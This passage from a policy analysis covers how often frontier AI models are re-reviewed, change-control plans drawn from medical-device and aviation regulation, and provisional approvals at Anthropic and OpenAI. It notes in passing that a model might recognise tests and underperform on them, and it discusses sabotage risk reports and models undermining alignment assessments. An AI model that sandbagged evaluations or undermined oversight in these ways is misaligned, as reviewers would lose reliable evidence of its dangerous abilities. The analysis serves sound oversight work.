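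The code also calls for developers to forecast, for each risk they divide into tiers, when they will have a model above the highest tier their models have reached so far, and to explain their assumptions. These forecasts could help set the review interval, as the timing rule below shows. According to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the yearly review of the framework happens sooner if there is concern about the framework or the developer's compliance with it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that from 2 August 2026 the Commission could also request information, demand access to models and recall them.

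Under SB 53, developers largely decide for themselves what triggers another review. A large developer must publish a framework that explains what will cause it to update the framework and how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. It will be hard to show that a developer has broken a promise to retest "as appropriate".

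The argument for this approach is that companies have most of the technical expertise, and that lawmakers who set detailed rules too early may set the wrong ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, with the government checking what companies disclose. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. For the timing of reviews, the first useful evidence would be a comparison of companies' written triggers with the dates they actually retested.

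### How long a safety margin lasts

A review interval is short enough if the company can discover a problem and respond before the model becomes dangerous. Suppose a test raises the alarm when a developer's models reach a certain level of effective compute, and they become dangerous at b times that level. The factor b is the safety margin. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, then after t months it has grown by g^(t/12). The margin runs out when

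g^(t/12) = b,

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = 12 × ln b / ln g.

In the worst case, a model is just below the alarm level at one review and a better version passes it the next day. Nobody finds out until the following review, and the protections then take further time. If I is the interval between reviews and L is the lag from the start of a review until the protections work, both in months, the schedule is safe only if

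I + L ≤ 12 × ln b / ln g.

Anthropic's policy gives two hypothetical growth rates for effective compute. In the first, developers use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, so effective compute grows ninefold. In the second, progress is twice as fast, so one year brings as much growth as two years did before, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

| Growth in effective compute per year | How long a sixfold margin lasts | Longest safe interval with a two-month lag | Margin needed for a six-month interval and two-month lag |
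|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 9.8 months | 7.8 months | 4.3-fold |
| 81-fold | 4.9 months | 2.9 months | 18.7-fold |

A six-month interval and a two-month lag add up to eight months. At ninefold growth, the protections are ready almost two months before the margin runs out. At 81-fold growth, they are about three months late, and the ninety-day limit in the example would also be slightly too long.

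The six-month schedule can fail without the pace of progress doubling. A sixfold margin lasts eight months if effective compute grows about 14.7-fold a year. That is only 22% faster than ninefold growth on a logarithmic scale, where 81-fold growth is twice as fast as ninefold.

The faster case is now a practical concern. In an amended prospectus filed on 10 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold in its policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the company had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

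A review interval covers the months ahead, so a developer that expects the pace of progress to double should already be using the faster rate to set the interval. The 81-fold growth is still hypothetical after the announcement, because the ninefold baseline was only an illustration.

The lag deserves as much attention as the interval. An outside evaluation often takes about a month, and the imaginary developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case allowed another month for repairs, so these two steps alone take about two months. With a five-month lag, a sixfold margin would be too small at 81-fold growth even if the company tested every day. A company can cut the lag by pausing risky work until the protections are ready. OpenAI did this with Astra, and eleven days after the warning, a significant amount of training and evaluation was still paused because engineers had not yet moved it to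 more secure systems.

A compute trigger brings reviews sooner when compute grows faster, but it doesn't shorten the lag between the trigger and the company's response. If reviews come at every fourfold increase in compute and the safety margin covers a sixfold increase, compute can grow by a further factor of 1.5 before the margin runs out. The company therefore has 2.2 months to respond if compute grows ninefold a year, and 1.1 months if it grows 81-fold.

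### Problems with the rule

Effective compute is a poor proxy for dangerous ability. A better scaffold can improve a model without new training, while a large training run may add little to the model's knowledge of biological weapons. The formula also works for other measures that grow by a steady factor, so reviewers could choose one closer to the danger. Suppose they trigger a new review at a four-hour time horizon and think the danger begins at 16 hours. The margin is two doublings, or about 8.6 months if the horizon doubles every 131 days. But METR's time-horizon estimates for the strongest models are too uncertain to show whether any of them has passed 16 hours.

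Dangerous abilities may also appear suddenly even if the underlying skills improve smoothly. If an attack has 50 steps that all have to work, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about three attempts out of five. A test that counts only completed attacks would show almost no ability at first, then a sharp rise. Evaluators can get an earlier warning by recording how far each attempt got. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its misalignment assessment the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale.

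Training can also produce jumps in capability. If a developer tests only finished models, and each new model uses ten times as much effective compute as the last, a sixfold margin can disappear between two consecutive tests. The developer would also have to test partly trained versions, and stop the run if one of them triggered a warning.

The margin is the hardest number to establish. Anthropic failed to establish its sixfold buffer in one domain and later replaced the number with informal estimates of how further progress would affect its models. If a company believes its margin is sixfold but it is actually threefold, then at ninefold annual growth the margin lasts six months instead of 9.8, and a six-month review schedule fails.

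The rule is therefore more useful for rejecting schedules than for approving them. A company that assumes a sixfold margin, expects 81-fold growth and has a two-month lag can't justify testing only twice a year. If a schedule passes, reviewers still have to ask where the margin came from, and they should repeat the calculation with a smaller one.

### Longer or shorter intervals

The best argument for longer intervals is that rushing makes tests worse. Anthropic found that testing every three months forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods. It takes time to elicit a model's capabilities well and to hire skilled people to attempt the same tasks. A hurried evaluation that finds nothing may do more harm than no evaluation, because managers will treat the result as evidence of safety.

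Shorter intervals between reviews leave less time for an unnoticed improvement to cause harm. They also give a company more results for estimating how quickly its models are improving. And a test setup that staff use every month is more likely to work when they need it urgently.

The timing rule makes it possible to compare the two. Suppose rushed tests miss so much that the alarm goes off at twice the intended level of effective compute. A sixfold margin then shrinks to threefold. With a two-month lag, the results are:

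| Schedule | 9-fold growth | 81-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Careful tests every six months | 1.8 months to spare | 3.1 months late |
| Rushed tests every three months | 1.0 month to spare | 2.0 months late |

With these invented numbers, Anthropic's argument for fewer and better tests holds at ninefold growth. At 81-fold growth, neither schedule works, but frequent tests do less badly. So faster progress weakens the case for long intervals, though it doesn't make rushed tests more reliable.

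A company can partly avoid this choice by running quick tests often and thorough ones less often. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes how OpenAI's framework uses both, which it calls "Scalable Evaluations" and "Deep Dives". Because the quick tests are likely to miss some of what a model can do, the company should set a low score as the trigger for an alarm. Each thorough evaluation then checks the quick tests. If a week of careful elicitation doubles a model's score, the company should lower the quick test's trigger further.

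Tests that take little effort to run are mostly automated, and automated tests don't suit some questions. For the biological-weapons filters in the example, the closing test is 400 hours of attacks by a red team. The company could replay old attacks every night, but it would still need people to look for new ones.

### Using several triggers together

Suppose the company relies only on its ninety-day review date. In week three, a customer builds a scaffold that greatly improves the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In week six, a researcher publishes a way past the filters. The reviewers do not consider either until week thirteen. Modification and compute triggers would miss both events, because the company has changed nothing. An incident trigger would bring the filters back for review in week six. A monthly early-warning test that tried new scaffolds might reveal the improved cyberattack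 ability in week four or eight.

Several triggers work better than one because they fail for different reasons, but they can still fail together. If a model recognises tests and performs worse on them, the scheduled review, the early-warning test and the check after a modification may all be falsely reassuring. A fourth test of the same kind would help little. The company would learn more by monitoring real use, which doesn't rely on tests.

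More triggers also mean more false alarms, and staff who have investigated twenty of them may not take the next one seriously. Most alarms should therefore start a small check, with a full review only if the check finds something. This is roughly how the European code works. For dangerous abilities, the system's access should be restricted before the check begins. If an early-warning test shows progress on the staged attacks, any command-line access should end that day and return only after the reviewers have looked at the result.

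Companies often word their commitments so that acting on them is optional. Under its governance framework, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests at suitable trigger points, and Google DeepMind "may" test more often if its safety margin looks too small. Stelling and colleagues found similar wording in most of the frameworks they studied, even for decisions as important as pausing development. Some flexibility is sensible when the tests keep changing. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has ignored a trigger if the company never had to act on it.

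When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risks, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons may no longer hold. The company in the example could make its triggers firmer by doing the same and attaching an action to each condition. For example, if the model completed even one staged attack, the command line would stay off. If the red team got past the filters in less than half the time it needed before, sales to new customers would stop until the reviewers had met. If there were more suspicious conversations than staff could read for three days in a row, the company would limit use until staff caught up.

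## Which changes need a new approval

A modification trigger works only if someone can tell which modifications require a new review. The company in the example will change its product dozens of times before its approval ends, and many of those changes will be as minor as a new button. Change control is the procedure for sorting changes into three groups: those the approval already covers, those the company only has to record or report, and those that must wait for a new review.

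Medical regulators have long had to decide which changes need a new approval. Under FDA rules, a manufacturer that makes a minor change to a device documents it in its own files and, for a high-risk device, also mentions it in a periodic report. It needs a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to what the device is for. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024, manufacturers of 1,678 high-risk devices had filed 53,315 supplements to their original approvals, or about 32 per device. Yet the FDA expects devices to stay largely the same during their use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

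### The FDA's pre-approved change plans

In 2019 the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* suggested that a manufacturer could get future changes approved along with the product. It distinguished locked algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input, from adaptive ones, which change with use. AI devices on the market at the time were typically locked. Congress wrote advance approval into law in December 2022, so a manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for a change that follows an approved plan.

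The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a predetermined change control plan into three parts.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and its expected effect on performance. It also covers how often the manufacturer will update the system, whether people or software will make the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on more data from the same kind of patient or supporting another brand of scanner.

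The modification protocol describes how, for each change, the manufacturer will collect data, keep the test data separate, retrain the model, release the update, inform users and monitor the device afterwards. It also defines which results count as a pass. If a new version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and not release the version. It may repeat the test if the cause had nothing to do with the plan. That is fair if a scanner broke down, but a manufacturer that keeps finding such causes could eventually pass by luck.

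In the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the device with and without each change, and weighs the benefits and risks. It also has to consider how the changes interact and what their combined effect is. This analysis should catch problems like OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which combined changes that had each looked beneficial.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release a significant update without a new submission if the plan lists the change and the company followed the protocol. It must keep the records. If the plan doesn't list the change, the ordinary rules apply. If the plan lists the change but the company departed from the protocol, it will probably need a new submission. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model as planned but has to use a different reference standard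 for the correct answers, so the agency would require a new submission.

That is much stricter than the NRC's review of the V.C. Summer plant, in which staff accepted departures that served the purpose of the guidance. The difference makes sense because NRC staff examined each departure themselves, whereas under a change plan nobody at the FDA checks the new results before the update reaches patients. A manufacturer that releases a significant change outside its plan also risks seizure of the product or a court injunction.

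A plan can't give a device a new intended use, and changing the plan itself generally requires another submission. The FDA issued the current version of its guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. That version has the same three parts. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that the guidance gives no blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

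### A patient monitor retrained on new data

Another of the FDA's hypothetical devices monitors the vital signs of intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The plan allows this if false alarms fall significantly and the device's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a set margin of the original's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but if, for example, the original detects 92% of emergencies and the margin is three percentage points, the retrained model must detect at least 89%.

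The manufacturer collects new recordings, sets some aside for testing and retrains the model on the rest. It then runs both versions on 1,000 emergencies that neither has seen. The original detects 920 and the retrained version 915. More precisely, the retrained version catches 25 emergencies that the original missed, and misses 30 that the original caught. The difference in sensitivity is −0.5 percentage points, and its standard error is about

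√(25 + 30) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0074,

or 0.74 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −2.0 to +1.0 points. Even the pessimistic end is within the three-point margin, so the new version passes on sensitivity. If false alarms have also fallen, the manufacturer can release it, update the labelling and tell the hospitals.

With the same proportions but only 200 emergencies, the interval would run from about −3.8 to +2.8 points and the update would fail. The rule therefore gives the manufacturer a reason to run a large test. If the manufacturer only had to find no significant difference, a small test would be easier to pass.

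Retraining on data from new hospitals can make a model worse at the hospital where it started, even if its average performance does not fall, so the plan should also set margins for individual sites and important groups of patients.

In the FDA's second version of this case, the retrained model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, which requires a new submission because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. New abilities are a bigger problem with general-purpose models because the developer may not notice them, and customers can use them even if nobody advertises them.

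At least one device has been through this process. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written in part by the manufacturer's staff, compares the original with an update that adds a second model and uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Both versions assessed the same 300 patients, and the plan set a margin of ten percentage points.

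Fibresolve's sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, which means it found three more of the 83 patients with the disease. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so the update was clearly within the margin but not clearly better. The manufacturer had already used these 300 patients to validate the original. Reusing them makes the comparison precise, but if the manufacturer did so for many updates, it might choose changes that happened to suit those patients.

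### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers use change plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4%) had a plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). For one plan in ten, the public documents did not list the permitted changes. The number of devices with plans may be growing, since Carvalho and colleagues counted 15 by the end of 2024.

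The FDA is willing to consider plans that let software update itself, and suggests that manufacturers set firm limits on these updates. But it does not appear to have authorised any device that keeps learning on its own while in use. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing medical AI, devices on the market are generally locked, and even a change within an approved plan needs controlled validation. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* reports that Chinese and Japanese regulators also tend to approve locked versions.

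### What Britain's AI Airlock found

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has studied the same problem with real products in its AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where companies and regulators can test how the rules would apply to new technology. The agency chose seven products from 51 applications for the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

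| Product | What it does | How the Airlock studied it |
|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Writes notes from medical consultations | Testing and workshop |
| Safe Summarisation | Summarises patient records for the National Health Service | Testing and workshop |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses tissue slides for bowel cancer | Testing and workshop |
| Nu & Aegis | Advises and monitors people losing weight | Workshop |
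| DeepX AI | Helps decide which skin lesions need attention | Workshop |
| Eye2Gene | Helps identify inherited eye diseases from retinal scans | Workshop |
| Octopath | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | Workshop |

The workshops, which were called simulations, were structured discussions in which regulators, doctors and manufacturers worked through scenarios. They provide evidence of how experts would classify a change, but little evidence of how often products fail.

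TORTUS uses a large language model to turn conversations into notes. Its intended purpose does not include diagnosis, but the model's output sometimes went in that direction, although nobody had planned this. Without active safeguards, about 39% of real-world notes contained signs of output outside the intended purpose. With safeguards, the figure was 20%.

These figures show that a reviewer can't rely on a language model's stated purpose to know what it will do. They don't show drift over time, because they compare notes with and without safeguards. One safeguard, meant to stop people from manipulating the model, worked much better in virtual tests than in practice, where users weren't trying to manipulate it. Another, which removed invented content, worked in both settings.

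A system can also change because people use it differently, even if its software stays the same. Participants worried that doctors would check the output less carefully as they came to trust it. The company's customers might do the same with contract summaries. The MHRA suggests monitoring signs such as how long doctors spend on a review and how much they edit.

At a workshop on 11 February 2026, participants tried out a draft flowchart for deciding whether a change is significant. Its questions covered the product's intended purpose first, then the product and model, and finally the likely impact. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports broad agreement that the technical size of a change does not by itself determine whether it is significant. For example, removing a doctor's confirmation step from DeepX AI could matter more than retraining the model.

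Participants thought a change plan could cover small changes to a language model's instructions, but usually not a switch to another version of the underlying model. Safe Summarisation's own plan did include such switches, with tests and human approval. The participants' stricter view seems right when another company supplies the model, since the manufacturer may not know what else has changed. Participants also wanted manufacturers to track the combined effect of small updates, though they could not say at what point a product becomes a new one.

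These were the participants' views, not MHRA policy. During the trials, British law had no formal provision for change plans, but a draft of the 2026 medical device regulations would add one for products that need outside assessment.

### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the Act's requirements. A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

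Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning in use don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's approach, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description has to be. A provider might write only that it will "improve accuracy through retraining" and then treat almost any update as planned. A more cautious provider might pay for a new assessment every time it retrains. Carvalho and colleagues make a similar criticism and point out that the Act calls for European Commission guidelines on substantial modification.

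Medical devices must also comply with EU device rules. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead manufacturers to sell static models. The reform would add change plans to the device rules, but these plans would cover only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies for approval.

General-purpose models come under a different part of the Act. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. The main indication is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power is easy to measure, but a company can weaken a model's refusals with far less of it.

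### No worse than the last version

Reviewers can also compare the finished new version with the old one, instead of listing every change in advance. If the old version was safe enough and the new one is no worse, they can argue that the new one is safe enough too. They then don't have to decide again how safe a product must be. Running both versions on the same tests also cancels out some of the tests' flaws.

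The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lets a developer do without independent outside evaluators for a particular risk if the new model is similarly safe to a reference model. This requires three conditions. The developer must not foresee a materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor differences. And the developer must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

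The reference model must have gone through the code's full assessment or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The developer must also have no reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The exception for older models is the weaker part, since an early release date is not evidence of safety. But the condition on benchmark scores means the lighter route will seldom help a developer's most capable new model and is more useful for smaller and cheaper ones.

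American device regulation relies much more heavily on comparison. Most manufacturers get permission to sell a device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026) reports that about 750 of the roughly 950 devices the FDA authorises each quarter take this route, and asks why AI devices should count as equivalent to their predecessors.

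Comparing an updated model with the older version is only as reliable as the evidence about the older version. If the company showed that its updated model was no worse than the version on sale, it would still have two deferred items, because nobody has finished testing the version on sale. Even if neither version completes any of the twenty staged attacks, the new one could be more dangerous, because twenty attempts are too few to rule out a modest difference.

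Small differences can add up if reviewers always compare a version with the one before it. Suppose they accept any update that is at most 10% more capable than its predecessor on some measure of dangerous ability. After eight such updates, the latest version could be

1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14

times as capable as the first, although every comparison passed. If reviewers instead compared each version with the last one to have a full review, the second update would already be 21% above the reference and would need a review of its own.

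The FDA partly protects against this. A manufacturer with a change plan has to test each update against both the original device and the latest version. Another manufacturer that wants to show its own device is equivalent must compare it with the version from before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA has cleared a modified version in a later submission, that version can become the new basis for comparison.

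### The Boeing 737 MAX

A notorious failure of change control involved flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

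MCAS was originally designed for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only when the wing's angle to the oncoming air and the g-force were both high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing based its early safety assessment on this version.

In early 2016 test pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to cover this and removed the g-force condition, which made no sense at low speed. The software then depended on a single angle sensor. Boeing also let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time, about four times as far as before. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could act again.

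After the accidents, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said the change had not triggered another safety assessment because it did not affect flight at higher speeds, which was considered the most critical phase. By this reasoning, the new use seemed no worse than the case engineers had already assessed, but that assessment did not cover software that could repeatedly push the nose down by the larger amount.

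Information about the change to MCAS did not reach everyone who needed it. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff had known about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed said they had not. In March 2016, a Boeing pilot had asked the training staff to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots learned later in 2016 how much MCAS had been expanded and did not tell the training staff. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022.

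In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading repeatedly set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The same software contributed to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, in which 157 people died. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States.

A review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Boeing had not updated the certification documents as MCAS grew, and information about the system was scattered among them. In 2020, a US House committee reported faulty technical assumptions and a lack of transparency at Boeing, and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA.

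Better change control alone might not have prevented the accidents. The House committee found that in 2012, before the expansion, a Boeing pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash, including a badly calibrated sensor. But a new assessment in 2016 would have given engineers a clear occasion to ask what one faulty sensor could do. The revised software compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and can't overpower the pilots.

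For an AI system, the equivalent of MCAS's 2.5 degrees is what it can do without a person's agreement, such as running a command or making a payment. Reviewers should treat any increase in this authority as a major change, however little code it takes. They should also use the approval record to find and tell everyone whose assessment relied on the old limit.

### A change plan for a general-purpose model

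The patient monitor has a single function, so its manufacturer can list the likely changes and attach a test to each. The company's model does office work and programming for two hundred businesses, and no list of tests could cover everything customers use it for. Retraining it to write better spreadsheets may also change how it handles legal questions.

The tests would also have to set a maximum for the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, whereas the patient monitor's tests set a minimum, requiring the new version to detect nearly as many emergencies as the old one. The company updates the model partly to improve its programming ability, which is likely to make it better at cyberattacks too. A successful update may therefore be one that should go back to the reviewers.

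Even a plan that set such maximums would cover only the abilities the developer thought to test, and developers can't describe in advance everything a model will learn. This is the strongest reason to keep new weights outside a change plan.

The company could still get advance approval for narrower changes around the model. The tests below are invented.

| Planned change | Test before release | When it needs a new review |
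|---|---|---|
| Retrain the filters on newly discovered attacks | Filters block the new attacks and at least as many old ones as the approved version | Filters get weaker on any dangerous subject |
| Reword the model's standing instructions | Refusals and contract summaries stay within set margins | New wording gives the model a new task or removes a safety rule |
| Add documents to the search tool | Accuracy stays within a set margin, and hidden instructions in the documents have no effect | Documents contain restricted technical information |
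| Offer a smaller, compressed copy of the model | No higher scores on dangerous tasks and no weaker refusals than the approved version | Any dangerous score rises, or customers can download the copy |
| Add more business customers | Staff can read every suspicious conversation on the day it is flagged | Company drops identity checks or opens the service to the public |

Each test should compare the new version with the one that had the full review. The plan could also limit how many changes the company can make before another check of the whole system, for example to ten. Otherwise the company might reword the instructions in May, compress the model in June and double its customers in July without anyone testing the combination.

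The company should be free to tighten safeguards immediately and report the change afterwards, but it should test the result soon, because a change meant to help can do harm. MCAS did, although it was meant to make the aircraft easier to handle. A stricter filter can too, for instance by stopping a security team from analysing an attack in progress.

The model update due in week thirteen has new weights, so it does not fit any row of the table. It needs a new review, but the company can reuse some of the old evidence. The identity checks work the same way whichever model is behind them. The procedure for reading suspicious conversations also works the same way, as long as the update doesn't produce too many of them. The reviewers should focus on the staged attacks, the filters and whatever the new model can do that the old one couldn't.

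## How AI developers approve models provisionally

Since 2025, large AI developers have tested updated models and still been unable to tell whether the models could give a novice real help with a biological weapon. A model might answer written questions about viruses well, but nobody knows how much those answers would help in a laboratory. Developers usually release such a model with the safeguards they would want for a more dangerous one, and leave open whether it has crossed the capability threshold.

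### Applying the stronger safeguards first

Anthropic provisionally approved Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the ordinary level, and ASL-3 added protection against theft of the model's weights and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it could not clearly rule out the need, which it had done for every earlier model.

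Part of the evidence came from a trial in which small groups of people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. In its system card for Opus 4, Anthropic reported an average score of 25% for people who had only the internet and 63% for people who also had the model without its safeguards. Writing a plan is far from acquiring a weapon, and the model's results on other biological tests were mixed.

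Anthropic added filters that screen questions and answers while Opus 4 is in use, and tightened security around the model's weights. It called these protections precautionary and provisional, and said it might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold that requires them.

OpenAI has a threshold called High, one step below the Critical threshold that its Astra model later met. In biology, a model counts as High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs, as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent met this threshold. It did the same with the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August. In February 2026 it extended the practice to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had tested that model on hacking competitions,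 known software flaws and simulated networks, and regarded strong results on all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

In the terms of an interim approval, the deferred item is whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the safeguards are the compensating measure. This is a good default because the safeguards stay on if nobody ever answers the question. Unnecessary safeguards on a harmless model use some computing power and annoy biologists whose legitimate questions the filters block, but leaving safeguards off a dangerous model could lead to deaths.

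These provisional approvals have no deadline and no test that would settle them. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The same tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. To find out more, the company had supported a laboratory trial with 153 novices in summer 2025. About 5% of those with AI models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial neither showed that the models helped nor ruled it out. More powerful models were also available by the time the trial finished.

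Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold does little harm if the company keeps its safeguards on, but it makes others harder to persuade to act. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to bring to governments and competitors. It found that its own uncertainty weakened the case for industry-wide action.

The technique also depends on the safeguards being on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February. Contractors are easier to identify than anonymous customers, so the gap was probably less dangerous than one might assume from the number. Still, the filters were the reason for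 accepting an unanswered question, and they had been off for a large amount of use. A reviewer should check which traffic a safeguard covers as carefully as how well it resists attack.

### A safety case in place of a verdict

Anthropic had more trouble with its threshold for AI research. Under its policy until February 2026, the threshold was the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them.

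Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but conceded that it was getting harder to be sure. Its evidence included a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Employees know the work well, but 16 opinions are weak evidence for such a decision.

Anthropic did not want to rely on such judgements alone. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The report for Opus 4.6 was another precaution, but it consisted mainly of an argument, roughly the safety case that a model above the threshold would have needed. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4.6 was above it.

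For its pilot report on Opus 4, Anthropic stopped collecting evidence on 20 August and finished writing on 26 October, after it had released a successor to the model (Anthropic, 2025). The delay did no harm because nothing depended on the pilot. In a real approval, the same delay would have meant approving a model after customers had started using its successor.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 starts with what the company expected, given its experience with earlier models and the incentives in training. It then presents the company's alignment assessment, which found no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, and argues that the model could not have undermined that assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. This last claim will get weaker as models improve. A successor that handles complex tasks reliably would need a different argument, even if it behaved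 just as well in the tests.

METR (2026) reviewed the report with access to the unredacted text and thought it generally represented the evidence clearly. But in May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's first company-wide Risk Report, also from February, did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully, which had become the main question by the autumn.

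### The policy that replaced fixed levels

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its system of escalating levels with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised that if a model crossed a threshold, the company would have the matching safeguards in place before going ahead. The new policy separates the protections Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic does not commit to adopting the second group alone.

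Anthropic argued that thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected and that governments had been slow to act. It also doubted that it could meet its own higher levels alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that security against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is not currently possible. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

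The company also argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

Anthropic now commits mainly to explaining itself regularly through its Risk Reports. Each report uses information up to a set coverage date. It covers the models publicly available on that date, along with any internal model in use by then that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It automatically includes any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research.

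Between Risk Reports, Anthropic can start using such a model internally. The next report must describe how Anthropic made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable given what the company has learned since. This review is a sensible way to learn from mistakes, but it can't prevent them, and by the time it happens the model may have spent months writing the code that trains its successor.

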